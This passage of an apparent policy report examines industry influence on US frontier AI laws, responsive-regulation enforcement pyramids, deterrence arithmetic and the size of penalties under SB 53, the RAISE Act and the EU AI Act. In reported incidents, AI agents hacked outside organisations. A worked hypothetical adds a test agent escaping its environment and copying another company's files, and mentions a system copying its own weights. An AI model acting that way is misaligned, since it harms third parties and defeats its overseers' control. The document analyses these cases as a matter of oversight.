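| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and other direct contact | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Gaining deference through expertise or prestige | 7 |
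| Media capture | Shaping coverage, for example through sponsored content | 7 |

Developers can set the agenda simply by repeating that regulation would make America lose its race with China. They can also, more subtly, shift a political argument to technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, which it knows better than anyone and can produce at will.

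The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often it worked. The interviewer showed them a list of channels beforehand, which probably influenced their answers. The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most experts did not think US policy was already captured. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

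The experts said much less about enforcement, probably because there was hardly anything to enforce in early 2024. One recalled that Facebook had allowed racially targeted housing advertisements, and that enforcers had failed to apply some old rules online for as long as ten years because they did not understand what was happening. Companies benefit from weak enforcement whether it comes from capture or, as seems more likely here, from a lack of capacity.

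*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material in public comments on federal AI policy. The study used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. At equal length, businesses' comments supplied less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory that companies capture regulators through information. However, the study covers only public written comments, which would look much the same if companies had done their persuading in private meetings.

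Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, call the capture of AI regulation an emergency. They defined 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. That total is weak evidence of capture in the sense used by Carpenter and Moss. The mechanisms include breaking existing laws and exaggerating what a technology can do, which may be bad conduct but does not necessarily influence a regulator. Two people annotated each article, and they chose identical labels for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. The results also depended on how articles were selected. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from a pool the researchers had collected, but in only 3 percent of the 75 they found by systematic search. Birhane and colleagues describe their work as interpretive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs.

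They also repeat a claim about the EU's code of practice, which AI providers can use to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Industry took part in the drafting, and each draft was allegedly weaker than the last until protections for human rights became optional. Documenting industry influence would require comparing the successive drafts with what companies asked for at each stage. Without that comparison, the claim remains an allegation.

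### How the bills changed

Drafts of state bills show what changed, even when nobody admits to having asked for the change. Governor Newsom vetoed California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI developers, Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm a model causes | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalties | Civil, after an amendment removed criminal ones | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million |

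Industry opposition, the governor's position and political caution may all help explain why SB 53 dropped the liability provisions of SB 1047. Critics of SB 1047 included OpenAI, Anthropic, the California Chamber of Commerce and members of Congress such as Nancy Pelosi. One of their arguments was that the bill could harm small open-source developers. Legislators responded before the veto by replacing criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowing the attorney general's powers, according to the news site techyes. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition to the bill. Governor Newsom said he vetoed it because regulation must be based on evidence and science, according to the law firm Linklaters. He then commissioned a report from AI experts, and *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents SB 53 as enacting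 their recommendations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that Wiener ended one message announcing the new version with the words "No liability".

Outside audits were among the main recommendations of the experts' report, so the report cannot explain why they were dropped from SB 53. The bill still required them when it reached the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides behind closed doors which bills survive. It came out weaker on 29 August 2025 and was amended again on 5 September. Late changes also narrowed the rule on reporting stolen model weights. The July draft made companies report any theft that could create a safety risk, but the final law requires a report only if someone dies or is injured.

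Wiener's spokesman said the changes came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a technology trade group. His staff told the Public Press they could not say who had been involved in particular edits. According to CPO Magazine, Wiener partly credited the bill's passage to working more closely with the companies and the governor's office. These accounts confirm that the companies had influence but don't show which words they changed.

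OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that follow federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. SB 53 grants a small part of this request through its federal option for incident reports. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read unredacted safety plans, and the Chamber of Commerce attacked this handling of trade secrets. SB 53 gives the state no right to see what a company has redacted.

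Other late changes did little for the largest companies. According to aggregoctt's *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, one amendment reduced the duties of developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This helps smaller rivals and answers a common objection to SB 1047. Another change made the law stricter by lowering the number of victims in its definition of a catastrophe from 100 to 50, after a legislator questioned the higher figure in a hearing.

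The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed and sent to Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The replacement text now in the statute allows up to $3 million. In December 2025, Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reported that Hochul was considering a weaker version, shortly after Leading the Future began its first advertisements against Bores.

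The timing is suggestive, but those advertisements attacked a candidate for Congress, not the governor. Hochul may also have had other reasons to change the bill. California had just enacted a milder law, and matching it spares companies from working with two sets of definitions. On 11 December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, according to Bloomberg Government, and a governor might well narrow a bill to make a challenge less likely. The new text also includes a general rule-making power that companies had little reason to want, so it was not simply a concession to them.

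### The case for the companies

Frontier developers disagree about regulation. Anthropic criticised SB 1047 but was the only large developer to publicly support SB 53, and its side then spent heavily on candidates who want stricter rules. A sceptic could reply that SB 53 mostly obliges companies to write and follow safety frameworks, which Anthropic was already doing. One of Wei's interviewees suspected that large companies support such laws so that their competitors must bear the same costs. Both accounts could be true, but whether the rule is good matters more to the public than why a company supported it.

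Lobbying can also inform legislators. The same interviewee described a hearing at which former senior officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, gave Congress useful information mixed with points that served their employer. A legislature can use such testimony if it also hears from others and asks for evidence for its claims.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people worry about the wrong lobby. It says technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for *regulatory moats*, which are rules that protect established companies from competitors. It expects a central AI regulator to face pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and the health care industry. This is a fair warning about licensing schemes, but the argument is less reassuring about enforcement, where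 the danger is that companies get duties weakened or ignored.

### Which episodes amount to capture

Federal lobbying totals meet none of Carpenter and Moss's three requirements for proving capture. The midterm campaigns help show industry intent, because Leading the Future openly set out to prevent strict state laws, but nobody has yet shown that the campaigns changed a policy.

The veto of SB 1047 is harder to judge. The industry worked for it, but the bill's critics also included people with no stake in an AI company, and Newsom gave a reason that a governor free of industry influence could have given. Even someone who thinks the bill was well designed and its veto a loss for the public would need to show that the companies' pressure, rather than Newsom's own judgement, produced the veto before calling it regulatory capture.

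The deletion of audits from SB 53 comes closest to meeting the standard. An expert group appointed by the governor had recommended outside audits, so there is a benchmark of the public interest that the industry's critics did not invent afterwards. The final bill departed from that benchmark in a way that spared the largest developers cost and scrutiny. But evidence is missing on who asked for the deletion and why legislators agreed. They may have worried about the cost to the state or a shortage of competent auditors. An email from a company or trade group requesting the cut, followed by an amendment with matching wording, would make the charge much stronger.

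New York's penalty cut is slightly further from meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture. They accept the support of a legislative majority as one benchmark of the public interest. The $30 million maximum had that support, but so did the lower figure, because legislators had to pass the statute that replaced it. The companies' opposition to the Act is well documented, but there isn't good evidence of how it affected Hochul.

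None of these cases therefore proves capture, but they give reason for precaution, since in both states the sanctions against the richest companies fell tenfold during closed negotiations. All the cases concern the people who write the law. There is no comparable evidence yet about the attorneys general who enforce it, because these laws are so new.

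## The enforcement pyramid and how it would work for frontier AI developers

When a frontier developer files an incident report four days late, the state office that receives it has two poor options. A lawsuit would look petty and might cost more than the office could recover. If the office does nothing, the company learns that it can miss deadlines without penalty.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that an agency needs many steps between these two and a rule for moving among them. Under their rule, *responsive regulation*, a regulator should begin with persuasion and escalate only when a firm does not comply. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, a later article on how the public reacts to such enforcement, calls this arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years.

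### Two pyramids

An *enforcement pyramid* ranks an agency's sanctions from the mildest at the base to the most severe at the top, with wider layers for those it uses more often. Ayres and Braithwaite's example starts with persuasion and moves up through a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution and licence suspension to permanent loss of the licence. They expected the sanctions to differ between industries and cared mainly about the pyramid's shape.

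They drew a second pyramid for whole industries, which ranks regulatory strategies instead of sanctions. Self-regulation is at the base. The second level is *enforced self-regulation*, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state enforces them. The third is ordinary regulation where officials may choose whether to punish a breach, and the top level is ordinary regulation where they must punish it.

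The White House accord belongs at the base of this second pyramid. The state frontier AI laws are roughly one level up, since companies write their own safety frameworks and an attorney general can sue over a breach. But Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the regulator to approve a firm's rules first, and none of the three states does that. If the frameworks turn out too vague to enforce, a legislature could go up another level and write the containment or security standard itself. That prospect gives careful developers a reason to pressure careless ones, because the stricter rule would apply to all of them.

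### Why persuasion comes first

Persuading firms to comply takes fewer resources than punishing them. An inspectorate that punishes first will spend time in court that it could spend inspecting, and firms that expect punishment hire lawyers to look for loopholes. The agency then writes more specific rules to close them, and both sides end up arguing about wording while the real problem stays unsolved.

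Braithwaite's interviews with managers of mines, drug companies and nursing homes also convinced him that few firms have a single motive. Most executives want to make a profit, but also to obey the law and think well of themselves. Treating them as crooks can drive out their wish to obey the law. Staff also tell friendly inspectors things they would hide from hostile ones. For example, safety managers at coal mines sometimes took an inspector aside and pointed out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix.

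Persuasion alone fails with a firm that cares only about money. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the threat to the 5 percent was credible. His figures were impressions, not measurements, but they illustrate the reasoning that an agency should punish evaders mainly to keep the other firms cooperating.

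### Why a severe sanction makes the mild ones work

A warning letter works only if the company believes that something worse will follow if it doesn't comply. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, an early statement of this argument, says that a regulator can take a gentler approach when it has severe sanctions and a range of milder ones available. The theory therefore predicts that agencies with the most severe powers will rarely use them.

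Regulators need milder sanctions because the threat of an extreme sanction is not credible on its own. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a station off the air will almost never use it, and every station knows that. The state frontier AI laws have the opposite problem because they provide only for modest penalties. A developer willing to pay the maximum faces no further sanction under them.

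An agency can hide for a while that the sanctions at the top of its pyramid are weak. In a 1984 study of British water pollution inspectors, Keith Hawkins found that they got compliance by making prosecution sound inevitable and dreadful, although the fines were tiny. Bluffing is unlikely to work for long on a frontier developer, because its lawyers can look up how small the penalties are.

### The game behind the pyramid

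In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz modelled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period the firm can comply or evade, and the regulator can cooperate or punish. Within a single period, the firm does better by evading and the regulator does better by punishing, whatever the other does. But both do worse that way than if the firm complies and the regulator cooperates. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, the regulator can sustain cooperation with *tit for tat*, which means cooperating until the firm evades, then punishing until it complies again.

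A simplified version shows when the threat is large enough. Let g be the one-time gain from cheating, p the chance that the regulator detects it, and L the firm's loss in each later period under punitive regulation. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight that the firm puts on the next period compared with this one. A loss of L next period is worth dL today, the one after that d²L, and so on. These add up to L × d/(1 − d), and the firm suffers them only if the regulator catches it. The firm therefore complies if

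g ≤ p × L × d/(1 − d).

Suppose that skipping a round of containment tests saves a developer $10 million, and that punitive regulation would cost it $4 million in every later period.

| Weight on next period (d) | Chance of detection (p) | Expected loss, $ million | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 16 | Complies |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 | Cheats |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6 | Cheats |

At d = 0.8, the chance of detection must be at least 62.5 percent. At d = 0.6, even certain detection is not enough, so the regulator would have to raise L to about $6.7 million.

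The formula assumes that the punishment never ends, but under tit for tat the regulator is supposed to forgive. If d = 0.8 and the regulator returns to normal after four periods, the firm's discounted loss is about $9.4 million and it cheats even if detection is certain. If the punishment lasts five periods, the loss is about $10.8 million and the firm complies if detection is certain. A regulator can forgive sooner, but then each period of punishment has to cost the firm more.

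In the formula, the regulator also has only one chance to catch the firm. In reality, a whistleblower may reveal a hidden test failure two years later, which raises p. But a firm that gets away with cheating may repeat it and collect g several times.

### What a race does to the calculation

A race between developers lowers d. A company cares less about its relations with a regulator in three years' time if it expects the first firm to reach some capability will win most of the market, or if it may run out of money before then. The race probably also raises g, because saving two months is worth more when a rival is close behind.

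It can also raise L if the punishment delays the developer. A developer that must wait for an inspector before every major training run loses more when its rivals are close. In the example with d = 0.6, raising L from $4 million to $7 million would bring the expected loss to $10.5 million, enough to restore compliance when detection is certain. A penalty that a court imposes after four years of appeals deters a developer less when its rivals are close, because a racing firm heavily discounts it. The early punitive rungs for frontier developers should therefore delay the firm's work and follow quickly.

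### How good the evidence is

There is fairly good evidence that regulators with severe powers can still act gently. In 1986 Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite published a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. One group, which included the central bank and the regulators of drugs, broadcasting and oil rigs, could close a business or block a product that had been very expensive to develop, but hardly ever did so. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that these data cannot show whether the gentle agencies achieved more than the others.

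The same study found that agencies prosecuted less if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, if the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and if many inspectors had come from the industry. The game predicts this because repeated contact makes cooperation worthwhile, but capture theory predicts it too. An office overseeing a dozen frontier developers would fit this description closely, and its low number of prosecutions would not show whether the cause was cooperation or capture. As a safeguard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which gives public-interest groups the regulator's information, a place in negotiations and the power to enforce.

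Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, noted that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. They compared two versions of it with what large Australian businesses reported about their dealings with the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). In the "tit for tat" version, the regulator matches its toughness to the firm's last move. In the "restorative justice" version, it treats the firm with respect and helps it repair the harm.

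They found little sign of tit for tat. Where it did happen, it had a small effect on firms' conduct and none on their attitudes. The restorative version was more clearly linked with better attitudes, but not with better conduct. This is weak support for the pyramid but not a clear refutation, since a strategy that an agency seldom follows is hard to test.

A test of escalation needs firms that have defied the regulator and met a tougher response. Any general sample probably contains few of them, even one as large as that in Parker and Nielsen's *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, which covered 999 of the largest Australian businesses by number of employees. The ACCC may also be unusual. *The Fels Effect*, also by Parker and Nielsen, describes how its chairman Allan Fels used the media aggressively to promote tough enforcement, so even firms that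 had never met an inspector may have feared one.

On the *Responsive regulation* page of his website, Braithwaite lists more recent work that he regards as support for the pyramid. It includes a 2016 systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime, in which Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found the most consistent effect where agencies combined several kinds of intervention. That finding is consistent with the pyramid, but also with combining inspections, advice and fines in no particular order.

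The Australian Taxation Office also tried the model, on small building firms that kept income off their books (Shover, Job and Carroll, *Organisational capacity for responsive regulation*). Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, stresses that the authority should come back down the pyramid once a taxpayer cooperates. But a tax office deals with thousands of small firms and can compare them with one another. No study has tested an enforcement pyramid on frontier AI developers, and there may always be too few of them for a statistical test.

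### Three criticisms

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that a regulator should consider more than whether a firm complied, including how the firm thinks, what the agency's own institutions allow, how different tools interact, whether the regime is working, and how all of this changes. They worry that a regulator that has punished a firm will struggle to return to persuasion. They also point out that escalating step by step makes no sense where the risk is catastrophic.

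These objections are better reasons to adjust the pyramid than to reject it. An agency using the pyramid can still ask why a firm failed before choosing a response. A developer that reported late because its logs were a mess needs a different response from one whose lawyers held the report back. The catastrophe objection does require an exception to the rule of starting at the bottom. Baldwin and Black's advice is harder to put into practice, because it takes a lot of work for an office with few staff and because a company can more easily dispute a decision based on a reading of its culture than one based on a missed deadline.

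Neil Gunningham, who studies environmental regulation, doubts that tit for tat suits regulators who rarely see the same firm twice. A small factory inspected every ten years has no ongoing relationship with the regulator to protect. He and Grabosky also argued that the original pyramid relies too much on the state, when insurers, customers and auditors can also apply pressure.

His first point matters little here, since an AI regulator could speak to every frontier developer each week. But frequent contact does not guarantee that the regulator will regularly see what developers are doing, because most development happens inside the company. His second point is right, and Braithwaite has since drawn a "pyramid of networked escalation" in which the regulator brings in other parties as it escalates. For instance, a cloud provider or a large customer could demand proof that a developer had fixed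 a containment failure, although both may have their own reasons to keep the developer happy.

Steve Tombs and David Whyte argued in 2013 that responsive regulation had given British governments a respectable reason to cut workplace safety inspections and prosecutions. Politicians who wanted less regulation could adopt persuasion and quietly drop the sanctions. In Tombs and Whyte's view, the theory underestimates the power of business over the state, so the escalation it relies on does not happen.

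An agency that never escalates is not following the theory; Ayres and Braithwaite warned that persuasion at the bottom of the pyramid would fail without severe sanctions at the top. But this only partly answers the objection. If the conditions for escalation are usually missing where companies are powerful, the theory will be least useful where people need it most. The companies an agency would have to threaten can also lobby over its budget and powers. The practical remedy is to put the triggers and deadlines for escalation in writing in advance, so that a failure to escalate is visible and someone has to explain it.

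### The EU's ladder

The EU AI Act comes closest to an enforcement pyramid written into law for frontier AI. For general-purpose models it gives the European Commission these powers, which the AI Office exercises in practice:

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Require documents and other information needed to check compliance |
| Model evaluation | 92 | Test a model, itself or through independent experts, if the information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risk |
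| Requested measures | 93 | Ask the provider to comply, or to reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| Restriction or recall | 93 | Ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Fine | 101 | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act also allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it asks for information or measures. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's model, in which regulators back persuasion with the threat of sanctions.

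The Commission can fine a model provider for breaching its duties under the Act, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure. The fine therefore backs up each of the other steps rather than sitting at the top of a strict ladder, and a recall would often cost a provider more. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, cited in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance could hurt more than a one-time penalty.

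The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules for evaluations and fines, which entered into force on 10 August. The rules specify how a provider must give access to its model and how it can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two groups of them. The first group concerned security, outside testing and monitoring, and went to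 developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The second group is an example of escalation, because the companies received formal demands after staying out of the informal talks.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman told providers to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he mentioned recall as a possibility in extreme cases, which no one at the Commission had publicly done over specific incidents before. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Citing the Euronews report, *‘AI must remain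 under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the two companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen told ECO that the first step is always a request for information but investigations are also possible (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission asked which models had caused the incidents and what the companies had since corrected. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the matter as questioning on 24 November. By early December the Commission had not announced any model evaluation, requested measure, restriction or fine.

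After four months, the Commission was still on the first step. This is consistent with responsive regulation, in which an agency asks before it punishes, and four months is short for a new office. But the Commission might also have stayed there because it was reluctant to confront American companies. Its response to any incomplete answers in November would show more, because Article 92 would then allow an evaluation. California's attorney general moved faster, from an inquiry in September to a lawsuit on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

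Two problems could weaken the EU's ladder. The first is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents, since they happened during tests. The Commission could reasonably answer that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. But that duty may not help much with an experimental model that the company never sells. Even if the duty applies, the power to restrict or recall a model concerns its supply on the market and does not clearly extend to stopping an internal test.

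The other problem is detection. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. In the formula, p is then well below 1, so a threat that would work if detection were certain may fail. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff members were working on AI safety before enforcement began. The office has opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, according to Help Net Security, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The public complaint tool does not accept complaints about the duties of model providers.

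### A pyramid for a frontier developer

The pyramid below combines the EU's powers with provisions of the state laws. The deadlines are suggestions, and each should be shorter when a system is still causing harm.

| Rung | Trigger | Tool | Deadline for the developer | Existing legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conversation | A late report or a vague passage in a safety framework | A call, then written questions | 5 working days | EU: structured dialogue. US states: no special power needed |
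| 2. Formal demand | No answer, an incomplete one, or a credible tip | A binding request for logs and records, answered by a named executive | 10 working days | EU: Article 91. California: subpoena |
| 3. Examination | Records that conflict or leave a serious risk unexplained | Tests of the model and its containment by independent experts | Access within 5 working days | EU: Article 92. US states: no such power for the enforcer in the three Acts |
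| 4. Binding repair plan | A confirmed weakness that the developer agrees to fix | Published commitments with dates and outside checks | 30 days, with weekly progress reports | EU: Article 93. US states: a court-approved settlement |
| 5. Penalty | A false answer, a missed repair date or a repeated breach | A fine, plus closer supervision for a set time | Payment as ordered; correction within 5 working days | EU: Article 101. US states: civil penalties under the three Acts |
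| 6. Restriction | Continued breach, or a danger that repairs have not removed | A ban on a specific use, such as giving agents internet access | 24 hours, with a review after 14 days | EU: Article 93, for models on the market. US states: an injunction under another statute |
| 7. Shutdown | Defiance of a restriction, or a system nobody can contain | Withdrawal of the model and a halt to its internal use | Immediately | EU: Article 93 for withdrawal or recall; doubtful for internal use. US states: an injunction under another statute |

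The existing legal basis for a sanction may not be reliable. Most of the gaps are near the top of the pyramid and concern systems that a company runs only internally. To complete the pyramid, a legislature would need to let an enforcer examine these systems and order a temporary halt. None of the four laws requires a safety licence to develop a frontier model, so no enforcer can revoke one, which was the top sanction in Ayres and Braithwaite's original pyramid.

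The enforcer should publish the triggers for escalation and record its reason whenever one occurs and it decides not to escalate. It should keep some discretion, because an automatic penalty for every late report would bring back the legalism that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to avoid. A short written reason takes little effort and makes it harder for a friendly official to let a company off repeatedly without anyone noticing.

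### One case on the ladder

Suppose that on 1 March an AI agent that a developer is testing escapes its test environment and copies files from another company's server. Assume the incident is one that California requires developers to report within 15 days. The developer has not reported it by 16 March, and on 20 March the other company tells the state office.

The office starts on rung 1, because the delay may have an innocent explanation. It calls the developer and asks for a report within five working days. If the developer files a full report, names the cause and fixes it, the office can close the matter with a warning. The office collects no penalty, but the developer will probably report sooner next time.

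Instead the developer replies on 27 March that there was one incident and that it has disconnected the agent from the internet. On 10 April an employee gives the office logs of three incidents, the latest from 8 April. The developer's answer was false, so the office should skip to rung 5 while it uses rungs 2 and 3 to find out what else happened. A lie deserves a harsher response than a late report because the lower rungs depend on honest answers. If developers can lie with little penalty, p falls for every other violation too.

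The office should still find out whether the executive who signed the answer knew it was false, because a deliberate lie justifies the full penalty, while an honest mistake would justify a demand for better record-keeping. In the EU, the fine could be for the misleading answer itself. In California, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for the missing report, and perhaps another if the answer was a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

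On 14 April the enforcer tells the developer to keep the system offline until independent experts have tested the containment. Two days later the developer restarts the system because it has a release planned for May and a competitor is about to launch. This moves the case to rung 6. Another penalty would be a poor choice, since the developer has shown that it values the release more than the money. The enforcer needs to order the system stopped, and if the developer defies that order too, the case moves to rung 7.

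Here the existing laws differ from the model pyramid. California would have to ask a court for an injunction under a statute other than SB 53. The European Commission could threaten to restrict the developer's products in Europe, but the developer would argue that the EU AI Act does not cover an internal test.

If a court orders a halt and the developer obeys, the enforcer should lift the restriction once the experts have confirmed the repair. It should then return to rung 2 for perhaps a year, with monthly logs and unannounced checks, and leave the penalty in place. Returning fully to rung 1 in the same week would suggest that the defiance had few consequences, but permanent supervision would remove the developer's reason to cooperate.

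### When to start near the top

Gradual escalation depends on the regulator being able to correct a mistaken first response. If a developer misses a report, the office loses a few weeks. If a system is about to copy its own weights to outside servers, a five-day deadline for answering written questions could allow damage that no later order can undo. Baldwin and Black make an exception to gradual escalation for such cases. The exception needs limits, because officials will otherwise invoke it whenever they are in a hurry.

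A regulator should be able to skip the lower levels of the pyramid if serious harm could plausibly occur before the deadlines at those levels expire, and if no later sanction could repair it. The regulator should have specific evidence, such as logs or a reproducible test, but should not need proof that would satisfy a trial court. It should choose the narrowest measure that removes the danger. Often it will be enough to disconnect one group of agents from the internet, and switching off a product with millions of users would be excessive.

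Rough arithmetic can help a regulator decide whether to act before the normal process is complete. Suppose that process takes 30 days, and officials see a 3 percent chance of $2 billion in irreparable damage during that time. The expected harm from waiting is $60 million. If cutting the system's internet access for 30 days would remove the danger and cost the developer $10 million, the regulator should do it. But if officials have overestimated the probability tenfold, the expected harm is only $6 million, which is less than the order would cost. A two-day pause costing about $700,000 could still be worth it if the system's logs would show by then whether the danger is real. These probabilities are mostly guesses, so short orders with quick reviews are safer than long ones.

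Imminence alone is not a sufficient reason. If a developer is about to publish a misleading statement about its safety tests, a correction can repair most of the harm, so rung 2 is enough. Irreversibility is also not enough if the danger is a year away, because the regulator has time to ask questions and run tests. It should do so, and set a date by which it will act even without answers.

A regulator can start high on the pyramid without ruining its relationship with firms. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who enforced new energy-efficiency rules with an "inversed" pyramid, starting strictly and becoming more flexible once they knew how firms behaved and what they planned to do. This case counts against Baldwin and Black's fear that a regulator cannot easily move back down the pyramid, though energy-efficiency rules seldom involve an emergency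 or a company that can outspend the regulator.

The EU AI Act would permit such a start, at least for models on the market. Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask for risk reduction, but it can restrict or recall a model without one if the step is "necessary and appropriate". In the United States, a court can issue a temporary order within days if the attorney general has a statute or other legal ground for it. Either way, the developer should get a hearing soon after the order takes effect. By then the enforcer should have begun the examination it skipped, so that the hearing can be decided on evidence from the logs.

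## How large a penalty must be and which sanctions go beyond fines

An enforcement pyramid depends on sanctions that cost a company more than it gains by breaking the law. Economists have a simple rule for how large such a fine must be, and the fines in the state frontier AI laws fall far short of it.

### The deterrence condition

The rule comes from *Crime and Punishment* (1968) by Gary Becker, a Chicago economist who treated breaking the law as a choice with costs and benefits. Let G be the company's gain from a violation, p the probability that an enforcer catches and sanctions it, and F the penalty. The company expects to pay p × F, so if it cares only about money, it will comply when

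p × F ≥ G, which means F ≥ G/p.

Suppose a developer gains $500 million by releasing a model without the safety tests it had promised, and the chance that it will be penalized is one in four. To deter the developer, the penalty must be at least $500 million ÷ 0.25, or $2 billion. A fine equal to the gain would not be enough, because the developer would expect to pay only $125 million on average.

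One in four is a plausible estimate because a company pays only if someone notices the violation, the enforcer then sues and the enforcer wins. If the chances of these steps are 60, 60 and 70 percent, p is about 25 percent. If outside audits raised the chance of noticing to 95 percent, p would be about 40 percent and the necessary penalty would fall to $1.25 billion. Becker pointed out that the state can also spend less on detection and raise fines instead, since raising fines costs it very little. That works only until courts refuse to impose the fine or the company can't pay it.

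Becker himself wanted fines to reflect the harm to others, so a company would still break the law when it gained more than others lost. For a safety rule that everyone should obey, the company's gain is a more natural starting point for setting the fine. That gain is hard to measure because much of it may be a few weeks' lead over a rival. The condition also leaves out reputational damage, which adds to the penalty, and years of appeals, which lower the fine's present value by delaying payment.

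### What the current laws allow

The table below shows the maximum penalties and the largest gain that each could deter if p is one in four.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $250,000 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $250,000, then $750,000 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as in New York | $250,000, then $750,000 |
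| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher | $375 million, on a turnover of $50 billion |

The figures come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's text of A. 9449, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* and the European Commission's *Article 101*.

An attorney general would have to win 2,000 maximum penalties in California, or 668 in New York or Illinois, to reach $2 billion. New York's legislature first passed higher maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, but even those would have deterred only violations that gained a developer up to $2.5 million and $7.5 million, respectively.

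These sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $16.95 billion, according to The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026), which draws on the company's filing with the US securities regulator. That is about $128,000 a minute, so a $1 million penalty equals less than eight minutes of revenue, and the $1,000 daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement in New York or Illinois equals about half a second. For OpenAI, $1 million would be about 13 minutes of revenue, if the unnamed source in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) is right. The comparison between the two companies is rough because they have calculated revenue differently in the past.

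### How to count violations

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty "per violation" but has no rule for counting violations. Suppose a developer with three frontier models promises in its framework to check weekly that its test environments are secure, then skips the check on all three for 26 weeks.

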